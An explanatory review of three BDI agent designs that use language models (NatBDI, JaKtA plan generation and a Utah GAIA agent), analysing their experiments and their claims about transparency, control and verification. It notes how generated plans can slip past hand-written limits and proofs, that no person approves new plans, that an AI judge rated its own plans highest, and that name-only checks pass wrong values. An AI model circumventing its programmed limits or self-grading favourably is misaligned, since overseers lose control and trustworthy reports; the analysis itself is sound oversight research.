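Under this rule, each context sentence has to follow from a single belief, because the program never combines two. The example works partly because "you see a cupboard" and "the cupboard door is closed" are in the same belief. If the program had split them at the full stop, the model would have had to accept one half on its own for the example to work.

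NatBDI also treats a contradiction as just another no. Suppose the cupboard is open and the freezer is closed, and the model wrongly decides that the belief about the freezer entails "you see a closed cupboard". That sentence then counts as true, even though the belief about the open cupboard contradicts it, because one yes in the row is enough.

Finally, a plan cannot easily require that something is missing. An AgentSpeak context can require that the agent does not hold a certain belief, but NatBDI's template only joins sentences with AND. A developer could write "you do not see a thermometer", but some belief would then have to entail that sentence, and the simulator's descriptions mostly list what is in the room.

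An agent with more beliefs is also more likely to accept a false context sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that none of an agent's ten beliefs supports a certain context sentence, and that the model wrongly answers yes for 1% of such pairs, independently each time. The chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With twenty beliefs it would be about 18%. A longer context reduces this risk somewhat, since two false sentences would both be accepted only about 0.9% of the time with ten beliefs.

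Real errors are not independent, because the model gives the same answer every time it receives the same pair. It would repeat a mistake about the freezer on every visit to that kitchen, and it would never misjudge a pair it had once judged correctly. The 1% is also an assumption, because Ichida and colleagues do not report how often the model was wrong about their sentences. They could find out by having one person label the pairs by hand for a few days, since they report that RoBERTa-large processed 1,076 pairs in one task and 790 in the other.

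### What happens when no plan applies

If no plan applies, or if the plans run out before the agent reaches its main goal, NatBDI switches to a fallback policy. This policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

The network is a deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), which He, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* for playing text games. It turns the description of the situation into one list of numbers and the text of each possible action into another. It then combines the two to estimate the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. These estimates guide the agent's choice. He, Chen and colleagues also tested the network on reworded action descriptions and concluded that it was picking up meaning, not just memorising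 strings.

NatBDI wraps the chosen action in a single-step plan and carries it out like any other plan. The team trained a separate network for each task and limited the fallback to 50 turns so that a badly trained network could not run indefinitely.

### Results in ScienceWorld

The simulator is ScienceWorld, which Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) describe in *SCIENCEWORLD*. It models a house and its surroundings, with ten locations, up to 200 types of objects and 25 kinds of action, and simulates physical processes such as heat spreading from a stove to a pot. Its 30 tasks come from primary school science. A run scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit for intermediate steps such as turning on the stove, so an average of 0.67 doesn't necessarily mean the agent completed the task in 67% of its runs.

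Ichida and colleagues chose one hard task and one easy one. In the hard task, "melt", the agent has to find a substance, put it in a suitable container and heat it. In the easy one, "find a non-living thing", it has to pick up any non-living object and put it in a particular box. Each task has variations, which change details such as the substance or where objects are. They averaged the scores over 9 variations of "melt" and 75 of "find".

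| Task | Plans | Score | Earned by plans | Earned by DRRN | Actions from plans | Actions from DRRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
| Melt | 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 5.11 | 44.44 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 10.89 | 33.33 |
| Melt | 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 17.11 | 22.22 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 20.89 | 16.67 |
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
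| Find | 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.33 | 38.00 |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| Find | 23 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 7.64 | 13.33 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 9.19 | 4.00 |

The plans clearly made a large difference, especially in "melt". The action counts in the last column look like multiples of the 50-turn limit, averaged over the variations. With 13 plans, for example, the count is 16.67, which is what you get if the fallback took over in three of the nine variations and used all 50 turns each time. The score of 0.67 would then fit six complete successes and three runs that earned almost nothing. The counts for "find" follow the same pattern, with 4.00 corresponding to 6 of the 75 variations. The paper doesn't give results for individual variations, so this is a reconstruction from averages, but if it is right, the fallback never completed a task before using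 all 50 turns.

In some variations of "melt", the stove is broken and no plan covers the situation, so the agent has to improvise another way of heating things. Ichida and colleagues write that they expected the fallback to help here, but DRRN was too weak at this task. More training made no difference to the scores in "melt", and the scores in "find" eventually dipped. The team attributes the dip to overfitting.

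DRRN is also a weak baseline. The 0.66 in "find" is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator gives half the marks just for taking a non-living object, and a house contains many of those. When Wang and colleagues tested agents on the same task, an agent that picked random valid actions scored 0.63 and DRRN scored 0.56. On melting, the random agent scored 0.00 and DRRN 0.04. Their runs lasted up to 100 steps, so these figures are not strictly comparable with NatBDI's. Both agents also had help from the simulator, which gave them a list of valid actions at every step.

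The team then kept all the plans and swapped the NLI model:

| NLI model | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Score, melt | Score, find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.67 | 0.98 |

I think this is the paper's most useful result for understanding how the language model affects the agent. The plans were identical in all three rows, and changing only the model raised the "melt" score from 0.23 to 0.67. In "find", MiniLM with 30 plans scored barely higher than DRRN with none.

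A gain of six percentage points in accuracy, from BERT to RoBERTa-large, went with a doubled score in "melt". Ichida and colleagues explain this by the way plans nest. If the model misjudges the context of a plan for an early subgoal, the agent may find no plan for it, or pick an irrelevant one, and it never reaches the later subgoals. With RoBERTa-large, the agent used between five and six plans in an average "melt" run. Suppose a run needs six correct selections in a row. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all six are right 74% of the time, and at 90% this falls to 53%. (These percentages are again assumed.)

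With only nine variations of "melt", one success or failure moves the average by up to 0.11, so a single run could account for the gap between MiniLM and BERT. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa-large is less likely to be due to chance, and the three models rank in the same order on the 75 variations of "find". Newer models would probably label these short sentences more accurately, but the largest model the paper tests is RoBERTa-large.

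### Where the plans came from

The plans came largely from solutions to the tasks. The NatBDI team wrote plans after analysing annotated step sequences that ScienceWorld's developers supply for both tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, such sequences come from hand-coded programs that solve every variation. To move between rooms, the NatBDI team used a heuristic search to find nearly optimal routes, then turned each move into a plan whose context is the current location. The paper later describes the plans as "manually designed", which leaves out the automatic route search.

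The main comparison is between an agent that has most of the solution in writing and one that had to discover it by trial and error, so the first agent's win is unsurprising. The result supports the practical argument for NatBDI, that a developer who knows how to do something can write it down instead of retraining a network. It is much weaker support for the claim that plans "dramatically increase the reasoning performance" of the agent, since people and a search program had done most of the reasoning in advance. The paper doesn't say whether the team took the plans from solutions to the same variations on which it tested the agent.

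Language models can still score poorly after training on these expert solutions. Wang and colleagues trained two models, each with 11 billion parameters, on more than 200,000 examples from the solutions. The models scored 0.00 and 0.01 on melting, and 0.19 and 0.17 on finding a non-living thing. NatBDI got far better results from the same kind of material with a much smaller model, although the two earlier models were tested on unseen variations.

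The experiments do not compare NatBDI with an ordinary BDI agent that has the same plans. ScienceWorld generates its descriptions from templates, and the published examples of a kitchen and a workshop both begin with "This room is called the". A programmer could probably test most of the contexts with a few fixed text patterns, which would never confuse a freezer with a cupboard. Such an agent might well match or beat NatBDI's scores. An NLI model should be more useful where people use their own wording, as ChatBDI's users do, but the team did not test NatBDI with reworded observations.

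### What a reader of the beliefs can find out

Ichida and colleagues make two claims about people's control over the agent: its mental states are open to scrutiny, so people can understand its behaviour, and plans in English help to avoid unintended conduct. The abstract of Ichida's doctoral thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments* (2025), goes a little further and calls the agent "transparent and human-understandable". The 2024 paper makes no verification claim and names no property that the team has proved or would like to prove. Any proof about which plan the agent adopts would have to account for the NLI model's answers.

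The claim about scrutiny has some merit. If the agent tries to open a cupboard that is already open, a developer who has logged the matrix can look up the plan, find the row for "you see a closed cupboard", and see which belief wrongly received a yes. DRRN has nothing comparable to inspect. The matrix is quite a good debugging tool, and using it requires no knowledge of AgentSpeak.

But the developer can trace the decision no further than that cell. They can read the belief and the context sentence, but have no explanation of why the model, which has 355 million parameters, decided that one entailed the other. The paper describes the language models in NatBDI as black-box components and criticises agents that rely on such models alone. The developer can reword the context sentence and try again, but can't predict how the model will judge the new wording against the other beliefs.

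The English wording may make the condition look stricter than it is. Someone who reads the metal pot plan will assume that the agent opens the cupboard only when it is closed. The actual condition is that the model returns yes for at least one belief, and NLI models are known to return yes just because two sentences share many words. The team tried to check for this by measuring the overlap between beliefs and context sentences, and reports that it was low. However, the paper first defines overlap as the number of words the two sentences share, and then as the number of words in the belief that are absent from the context. A low number would mean opposite things under the two definitions, so the measurement is weak evidence that shared words did not cause the model's yes answers.

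The paper reports no test of the claim on people. An obvious test would be to show participants the beliefs and plans from a run and ask them to predict the agent's next action or explain its last one. The paper also doesn't report any non-specialists writing plans, although making that possible was one of the system's main purposes.

The fallback policy, DRRN, is also opaque, and it chose a large share of the actions. In "melt" with all 13 plans, the average run had about 21 actions from plans and 17 from DRRN, or about 44% from DRRN. In "find", DRRN's share was about 30% with all 30 plans and 92% with 8. For each of these actions, the record would contain a one-step plan produced by DRRN, with no readable context. With the full plan libraries, DRRN's actions added nothing to the score (0.00 in both tasks), so the team could have switched the fallback off without measurably lowering it.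 Outside a simulator, an agent that stops and reports that it has no plan would often be preferable.

The claim about unintended conduct has the least evidence. A NatBDI plan specifies what the agent should do in a situation, but it cannot forbid anything. A developer who doesn't want the agent to heat a wooden cup can write plans that always use the metal pot. If none of those plans applies, the fallback, DRRN, may still choose the wooden cup if the simulator lists that action as valid. A sensible plan can also run at the wrong moment because the NLI model evaluates its context incorrectly. The experiments measured scores and counted actions, but did not record how often the agent did something its developer would have objected to. DRRN did choose fewer actions when the agent had more plans, which is presumably an improvement.

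### A proposal to rebuild NatBDI on an existing framework

The team wrote NatBDI's interpreter from scratch in Python and published the code. The University of Manchester's *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a two-page research proposal dated 4 January that contains no results, suggests reproducing the work inside an existing BDI framework. The candidates are Jason, Gwendolen and SimpleBDI, and the first milestone is to find out which is easiest to extend. The project would then add beliefs and plans in English and test the result on more ScienceWorld tasks than the original two.

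If time allows, the project would also add another fallback, in which the agent asks a person what to do and adds the answer to its plans. With the broken stove, a user could tell the agent once to try the blast furnace, and the agent would have a readable plan for the next time, whereas DRRN used up its turns and left nothing that a person could check.

The proposal does not mention verification, but the choice of framework could affect it. The AJPF model checker can already check Gwendolen programs, so it could check most of the reasoning cycle in a version built on Gwendolen. It could not check the test of a plan's context, because the NLI model would replace Gwendolen's own test.

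## JaKtA: a language model writes new plans while the agent runs

In NatBDI, people write every plan in English, and a neural network picks single actions when no plan applies. In a design from a group at the University of Bologna, a language model writes one or more plans when the agent has a goal and no plan for it. The agent adds them to its plan library, and the ordinary reasoning cycle continues. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) describe the design and a small experiment in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*. Battistini, a member of the team, documents the code and reports a larger experiment in a master's thesis with the same title.

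The prototype extends JaKtA, a BDI language embedded in the general-purpose language Kotlin. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues introduced JaKtA in *Blending BDI Agents with Object-Oriented and Functional Programming with JaKtA* (2024). Its interpreter follows AgentSpeak, so plans have the usual trigger, context and body.

### The proposal for generative BDI agents

The general idea comes from *The Cognitive Hourglass* by Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024), a paper in a conference track for speculative work. They worried that developers were building agents directly from prompts and dropping concepts such as goal, belief and plan, which people need to understand and control an agent. They wanted concepts like those of BDI to form a common layer between people and whatever AI technology is underneath, much as the Internet Protocol is a thin common layer that lets many applications run over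 many kinds of network.

They named "generative BDI architectures" as one direction for research. These would keep the BDI reasoning cycle and use generative AI in key steps, for instance to manage beliefs, goals and intentions. They described the idea in a single sentence and did not offer a design. Two of them, Ricci and Burattini, then worked on the JaKtA system, which uses a language model only to write plans.

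Ricci and colleagues also wanted constraints (including safety rules) and explanations to pass through the common layer. In the JaKtA prototype, however, the model returns plans and a short description of any new goal or belief it introduces, but no reasons for the plans. Developers can add their own constraints only as English sentences in the prompt.

### When the agent requests a plan

A programmer can request a plan explicitly by putting the action `generate_plan` in the body of another plan. Battistini points out that anyone reading the program can then see which goals depend on the language model. Alternatively, when a goal fails because the agent has no plan for it, a built-in plan automatically calls the language model and then adopts the goal again. If the model produces nothing usable, the goal fails, as it would in ordinary AgentSpeak. Since a model may take several seconds to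 answer, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so the agent can continue its other work.

The two accounts differ on when automatic plan generation starts. Ciatto and colleagues write that it starts when the agent has no applicable plan. According to Battistini's thesis, the code starts it only when no plan's trigger matches the goal. For example, the delivery robot might have its delivery plan but not believe that the parcel is available. Under the paper's wording, the robot would request another delivery plan, and the model might write one that ignores availability. According to the thesis, the program instead logs the failed condition and generates nothing.

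The stricter rule is safer because programmers often use a plan's context to make an agent refuse something. For example, a domestic robot that refuses to serve its owner too much beer should not then request a plan that gets around this limit.

### What the model receives and returns

The prompt begins with general instructions: what a BDI agent is, the three parts of a plan, the format of the answer, and advice such as keeping plans as general as possible. The program then adds information about the particular agent:

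- the kinds of belief the agent can have, such as `obstacle(Direction)`, so that the model can write a condition about obstacles even when the agent sees none
- the agent's current beliefs
- the kinds of goal it can have, and the goals it already has plans for
- the actions it can carry out
- the goal that needs a plan

The paper's design also calls for information about existing plans, but Battistini's template seems to give the model only their triggers. The model could then use an existing goal as a subgoal without being given the conditions under which the agent can achieve it.

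In the agent's code, the programmer describes most items in English. One template for `obstacle(Direction)` produces "there is an obstacle to the north" and similar sentences for the other directions. The descriptions are there because programmers don't always choose clear names, and models depend heavily on names. Battistini cites experiments in which GPT-4 solved 34.3% of a set of block-stacking problems when given one example, but only 4.3% after researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with arbitrary tokens.

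The model answers in YAML, a common format for configuration files, because it has probably seen far more YAML than AgentSpeak in training. Here is one plan that DeepSeek V3 wrote for a robot looking for its home:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(home)
CONDITIONS:
  - there_is(home, here)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute stop()
```

A conventional parser converts each block into a JaKtA plan. The event becomes the trigger, the conditions the context, and the operations the body. The program adds the new plans to the library. The interpreter then matches their triggers and tests their contexts much as it does for hand-written plans.

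### A robot looks for its home

In the paper's main example, a robot stands on a grid. It can see the eight cells around it and move one cell in any direction. It has the goal `reach(home)`, its home is out of sight, and it has no plans. The prompt contains the goal, the action `move`, and beliefs such as `free(north)` and `obstacle(south)`. Ciatto and colleagues give these three plans as a good answer (with variable names shortened here):

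```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D) <- move(D).
+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _) <-
    ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

If the robot is already at the object, it has nothing to do. If the object is in a neighbouring cell, the robot moves there. Otherwise it steps in a random free direction and adopts the goal again. The variable X stands for any object, so the plans would also work for a box.

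The robot cannot see its home, so it selects the third plan. That plan's first step, `?random_free_dir(D)`, is a test goal, which is a request for information. The model has just invented this goal, so the agent has no plan for it and requests one. The example answer is a plan with an empty body, whose context is that D is free and is not `here`. The robot can now make its first move. It keeps exploring until it sees its home, then follows the second plan to get there.

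Nothing in that last plan is random, though. If the interpreter takes the first belief that matches, as Prolog does, and the beliefs stay in the order shown in the paper, the robot will always prefer north, and then west over east. On an open grid it would walk north to the border, west into the corner, and then back and forth between two cells forever, unless it saw its home on the way. The plan's name describes the behavior the team wanted, but its context produces different behavior. All four plans still satisfy every rule the team set for generated plans.

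The team uses this example to illustrate the design. The prototype in the thesis would not reach the last plan, because it automatically generates plans only for goals to achieve, not for test goals. Battistini gave the robot a ready-made action that returns a random free direction.

The thesis also reproduces answers from the models. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote five plans and invented two goals, `explore_for(X)` and `approach(X, D)`. A robot with these plans takes random steps until it sees its home, moves to it, and then adopts `reach(home)` again, which succeeds because home is now `here`. The answer is longer than necessary, but it is sensible and works for any object.

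DeepSeek's answer, which includes the YAML plan above, is more worrying. The action `stop()` stops the whole agent, which is harmless if the robot's only goal is to get home, but would make a robot with three parcels left to deliver abandon them. DeepSeek also declared a goal, `explore()`, and a belief, `visited(Location)`, that none of its plans use, even though the prompt requires the model to use everything it invents.

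### The "boundaries" and the checks

In their abstract, Ciatto and colleagues write that they "model the boundaries of the generative process". This most likely refers to four rules for generated plans:

1. No two of them may have the same trigger and context.
2. They should reuse goals and beliefs the agent already knows, where these help.
3. They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
4. They may not use actions the agent doesn't have.

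The model may therefore invent goals and beliefs but not actions. This boundary is natural because an action needs code or hardware behind it, while a goal is only a name until someone writes a plan for it. But the rules don't restrict when the agent may use an action. A generated plan could have the delivery robot execute `fetch(parcel)` with no condition about availability, and an earlier proof about the hand-written plans would not cover the new plan.

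The program enforces only some of the rules, and Battistini describes how:

| Requirement | What the prototype does |
|---|---|
| Each plan is in the right format | The parser keeps the plans it can read and records errors for the rest |
| No two plans share a trigger and context | A newer plan overwrites the older one |
| Plans use only known actions | The prompt forbids new actions, and an unknown action fails when the agent tries it |
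| The model uses every goal and belief it invents | The prompt requires this, but DeepSeek's answer broke the rule |
| The plans achieve the goal | No check |

The mechanisms in the first two rows have side effects. If the parser rejects one plan out of three, the agent may run with the other two, which might not cover every situation. The overwriting rule, as described, makes no exception for hand-written plans, so a generated plan could replace one.

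The program also tracks each step of a generated plan. If a step fails, it removes the plan from the library, but it never removes hand-written plans in this way. Once every step has succeeded, the plan counts as executable. Battistini says this doesn't mean the plan achieves its goal, "since no verification mechanism is in place". A bad plan may not produce a failure either. In the grid world, moving towards an obstacle has no effect, so a robot could walk into a wall indefinitely without the program detecting a failure.

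A JaKtA plan can require that a belief comes from the agent's sensors, but Battistini notes that agents with plan generation currently ignore where their beliefs come from. His wording suggests that this applies to hand-written plans too. If so, a message from another agent could satisfy a condition that the programmer meant only for sensor readings.

### Twenty runs on a grid

Ciatto and colleagues tested automatic generation with four models, five times each. The robot started without plans and had to reach its home, which it did in 11 of the 20 runs. The other columns give averages per run. "Misused" counts cases where the model used an existing goal or belief in a way that didn't fit its description.

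| Model | Reached home | Plans | Plans with variables | Redundant plans | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
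| Plans by experts | always | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five runs per model is a very small sample. A model with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

The quality measures predict success badly. Gemini used variables in every plan, wrote no redundant plans and misused nothing, yet it failed in four of its five runs. GPT-4.1 misused a goal once per run on average and always succeeded. The paper calls Gemini's result paradoxical but doesn't explain the four failures. It suggests that redundant plans lowered DeepSeek's success rate, but DeepSeek averaged only 0.4 redundant plans per run, or two out of 25 plans in total.

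The team also had a language model score the generated plans from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the experts' plans. GPT-4.1's plans scored 0.60, and the other models' plans scored below 0.50. The thesis used the same kind of score, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, as the judge. Gemini gave its own plans the highest average even though the agent reached home least often with them, which is a good reason to put little weight on the score.

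### A larger experiment

Battistini's experiment had 360 runs, with newer or lighter versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model ran ten times with every combination of three temperatures and three prompts. One prompt had no English descriptions, one included them, and one added "remarks", which were extra advice about the environment and how to use the actions. The robot started in the centre of a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Its home was in a corner, only two diagonal steps away, but obstacles blocked the direct route.

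| Model | No descriptions | Descriptions | Descriptions and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Almost no run succeeded without the programmer's descriptions, even though names like `move` and `obstacle` are very clear. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4.1 succeeded every time at the lowest temperature and 70% of the time at the other two. DeepSeek did much better here than in the paper, so neither experiment reliably ranks the models.

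The percentages leave out eight runs in which the agent requested plans more than once (nine times in one case). The agent never reached home in these runs. When the model breaks a problem into subgoals, the agent can request plans for them later, a feature that Ciatto and colleagues call powerful. The eight runs are the only evidence on this feature, but they are too few to settle much.

The generated plans also sometimes took far more steps to reach home than the reference plans, which averaged 33. In successful runs, DeepSeek's plans averaged 38 steps, Claude's 248, Gemini's 506 and GPT-4.1's 1,033. Battistini suggests that general plans sometimes sacrifice efficiency. But the reference plans are just as general, so either something else must be slowing GPT-4.1's plans down or a few extremely long runs are raising their average.

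### What the team claims

Ciatto and colleagues conclude that language models can write usable and reusable plans, and that the quality depends heavily on the model. They don't claim that the generated plans are correct. Some of the plans did work, which supports the claim that they are usable. The evidence for reuse is indirect, because it consists mostly of counting plans with variables and comparing plans with the experts' versions. Neither experiment tried one run's plans on another object or another grid. DeepSeek's successful plans in the thesis almost never used variables, so most of them would be useless for reaching a different object, such as a rock. Testing reuse would be cheap, since all 360 runs cost about a dollar, not counting DeepSeek, which was free.

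The paper describes the YAML format as "human-readable and debuggable", and the printed examples support this description. It also lists readability among the properties that are hard to measure automatically, but none of its measures covers it. The random-direction example shows that even a short, readable plan can mislead someone who trusts the names in it.

The team makes the stronger claim that keeping the BDI structure preserves the agent's "controllability, predictability, and explainability". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that BDI agents are predictable and controllable partly because a programmer has to anticipate every situation. Automatic generation removes this requirement. A developer can still read a new plan and predict what the agent will do with it, but the agent starts using the plan at once, and the published design has no step in which a person approves it. For many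 applications, developers could generate the plans in advance, review them, and then switch generation off.

The case for explainability is stronger, because each generated plan keeps a reference to the goal and settings that produced it, and the logging system can record the messages to and from the model. To find out why the agent stopped, a developer could trace `stop()` to its plan and the plan to the prompt, but this would not show why DeepSeek generated that plan.

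The team makes no claims about verification. They list runtime validation and verification as future work, to deal with hallucinations and inaccuracies in the model's output. They also want to study how the system handles badly written descriptions, several goals at once and changing environments. Battistini adds that nothing limits the growth of the plan library.

He also proposes a loop in which the model suggests plans and a separate program checks them. He considers BDI interpreters well suited to the checking because they report in detail how a plan ran, which would help the model repair a plan that fails. But running a plan tests it only in the situations that come up, and by then the robot has already acted on it.

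## The Utah agent: a language model in every phase of the cycle

The agent that Lawton and colleagues built at the University of Utah can call a language model in all seven phases of its reasoning cycle, whereas a JaKtA agent calls one only when it needs a new plan. The model writes the Utah agent's plans and uses general names for the values that change from one question to the next. NatBDI, by contrast, relies on handwritten plans without variables. Lawton and colleagues present their approach to plans as a departure from earlier BDI systems in general. That claim is too broad, because Ciatto and colleagues had already published work in which a language model wrote plans with variables.

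The technical report, dated May 2026, describes its evaluation as preliminary and the work as the first phase of a larger project. Later phases are meant to add a belief store that tracks sources and conflicts, consistency checks before the agent commits to an intention, a learned filter for intentions, and human approval.

The title also calls the agent "self-aware", which refers to how the team wrote its prompts. In several of them, the team explains how the program will use the model's answer, for instance that code will look up a belief by its exact name.

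### Running to the Moon at marathon pace

Lawton and colleagues illustrate the phases with a question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon at its closest approach if he could keep up his record pace forever. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints a further instruction to use Wikipedia's figure for the minimum perigee (the Moon's smallest distance from the Earth), which is about 356,400 km. At 20.9 km/h the run takes roughly 17,050 hours, so the correct answer is 17.

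| Phase | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Extracts beliefs and a desire from the question | Stores them |
| Formalize | Writes an intention and a condition for having achieved it | Stores both |
| Deliberate | Picks a plan from the library or writes a new one | Counts how often the agent uses each plan |
| Execute | Carries out each step, using tools | Works out which steps are ready and stores their results |
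| Verify | Translates or judges the conditions that fit no fixed pattern | Tests the other conditions and runs Prolog queries |
| Satisfy | Same as Verify, for the whole intention | Same as Verify, and looks for a final answer |
| Review | Keeps, rewrites or removes plans | Starts the review after every three intentions and saves the plans |

In the first phase, the model produces two kinds of belief. Schema beliefs describe the type of task, such as "task requires computing a ratio", and help find a suitable plan. Ground beliefs hold particular values under general names such as `numerator`. In the printed example, the distance to the Moon and Kipchoge's speed are both named `target_entity`. Later in the cycle, a new belief replaces any old one with the same name. If that rule also applies here, the agent immediately loses one of these values.

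In the second phase, the model turns the desire into an intention. It labels the intention `compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding` and adds a satisfaction condition, `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`.

To find a plan, the program sends the model a single prompt with the intention, the schema beliefs, the names of the ground beliefs and the entire plan library. The detailed description includes no separate model for natural language inference, although the abstract mentions matching by that method. A developer therefore sees only which plan the model picked and has no matrix to inspect, as there is in NatBDI. Because the prompt contains the whole library, the library can grow only as far as the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) allows. Lawton and colleagues nevertheless call the library unbounded and contrast it with memories that have to fit into that window.

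If no plan matches, the model writes one. The plan for the Kipchoge question looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
S1  Retrieve Kipchoge marathon pace in km/h      -> denominator
S2  Retrieve Earth-Moon min perigee (Wikipedia)  -> numerator
S3  Compute numerator / denominator              -> raw_result
S4  Round raw_result to nearest 1000 hours       -> rounded_result
S5  Emit the final answer                        -> final_answer
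```

The name after each arrow is the belief that the step should produce. Each step also has a postcondition, which for S1 is `ground_belief(denominator) is known`. S1 and S2 can run at the same time, and S3 has to wait for both.

Such a plan is supposed to work for any question with the same structure. The team's example is how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara. But S1 and S2 mention Kipchoge and the Moon by name, so an agent that followed them for the snail would look up the wrong things. The plan also has no step that converts hours to thousands of hours, so following it exactly gives 17000 instead of the expected 17.

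In the execution phase, the model receives one step at a time, along with the current beliefs and three tools: web search, a command line for calculations, and a file reader. It calls tools until it signals that the step is complete, then returns new beliefs. For S1, it might return `denominator` with the value 20.9 km/h and web search as the source.

The program then tests the step's postcondition. If the test fails, the program records the type of failure and returns to the third phase to replan, keeping the beliefs it has gathered. Once all steps are complete, it tests the satisfaction condition the same way. It also ends the run if any step's output contains the words FINAL ANSWER followed by a value. In the last phase, the model reviews the plan library using counts of each plan's successes and failures.

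### The three verification tiers

When the model finishes a step, it reports whether it met the postcondition. The program runs its own check rather than relying on this report. The check has three tiers, and the program uses the first one that can handle the condition.

Tier 1 is ordinary pattern matching. For `ground_belief(numerator) is known`, the code checks only whether the belief store has an entry named `numerator`. About 90% of postconditions have this form, because the prompts encourage the model to write them this way. The test needs no model call and, as Lawton and colleagues point out, nothing in it can be hallucinated.

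The value in the store can still be wrong. Suppose that in S2 the model finds 384,400 km, the Moon's average distance, instead of the smallest one:

1. The store now contains `numerator`, so S2 passes.
2. S3 divides 384,400 by 20.9 and stores about 18,392 hours as `raw_result`. S3 passes.
3. S4 rounds this to 18,000 hours and stores it as `rounded_result`. S4 passes.
4. S5 stores 18 (thousand hours) as `final_answer`. S5 passes, and so does the satisfaction condition.

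Every check succeeds, and the answer is wrong. From the description of Tier 1, any other number would have passed too.

Something similar seems to have happened in one of the team's runs. The agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 hours. Light takes exactly that long to travel 384,400 km, so the agent apparently had the wrong distance as well as the wrong speed. If its plan used the usual kind of postcondition, Tier 1 would have accepted both values.

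Tier 1 does detect missing results. If the search in S2 fails and the model returns no belief, the agent replans instead of attempting a division with a missing value. Tier 1 also detects results with unexpected names, such as a distance stored as `moon_distance`. Lawton and colleagues list this as a "verification false positive", because the model reported success and Tier 1 found no belief with the right name. The label is confusing, since the verifier rejected the step, and the model may have found the right distance. A test for the name alone cannot detect a wrong value with the right name, which falls under "bad retrieval", the most common type of failure.

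Tier 2 handles conditions that don't fit a pattern. The model translates the condition and the ground beliefs into a Prolog program, which a Prolog interpreter evaluates. This allows conditions about the values themselves, such as a requirement that `denominator` be below 50 km/h, which would have ruled out the speed of light. But the model has to generate the condition and translate it correctly, and the facts still come from the agent's own beliefs. A query that tests whether `raw_result` equals `numerator` divided by `denominator` would also succeed with the wrong distance.

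The agent rarely used Tier 2. When it did, the model often wrote Prolog that the interpreter could not evaluate. The team wants to improve the prompt to address this.

Tier 3 gives the condition and the agent's current state to a language model, which returns true or false. It can handle a condition like "the source gives the Moon's closest approach", and it might catch the mix-up between average and smallest distance. However, the team prefers Tier 1 because a model's judgement is expensive and prone to hallucination. They don't report how often Tier 2 or Tier 3 was correct.

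Lawton and colleagues call the three-tier system independent. It does not rely on the model's report on the step, but the model also writes the plan, the conditions and most of the values. A more independent check would get the distance from a second source and compare the two figures before S3 uses either.

### Five to seven correct answers out of 53

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions with short, unambiguous answers. Questions at level 1, the easiest of three levels, generally require at most one tool and five steps. People answered 92% of the questions correctly across all levels, while GPT-4 with tools answered no more than 30% correctly on level 1. According to *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), the benchmark's validation set has 53 level-1 questions, so the Utah team presumably used all of them. The team used a small model, Qwen3-8B.

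| Run | Plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first round only | 0 | 6 of 53 (11.3%) |
| Simulation, any of three rounds | 0 | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |
| Single pass with inherited plans | 52 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Single pass without inherited plans | 0 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |

In simulation mode, the agent gets three rounds. When it answers a question incorrectly, a language model revises the plan for the next round. This requires knowing the correct answers in advance, and the 13.2% figure counts a question as solved if the agent got it right in any round. The figure is therefore not comparable with the results of the two single passes.

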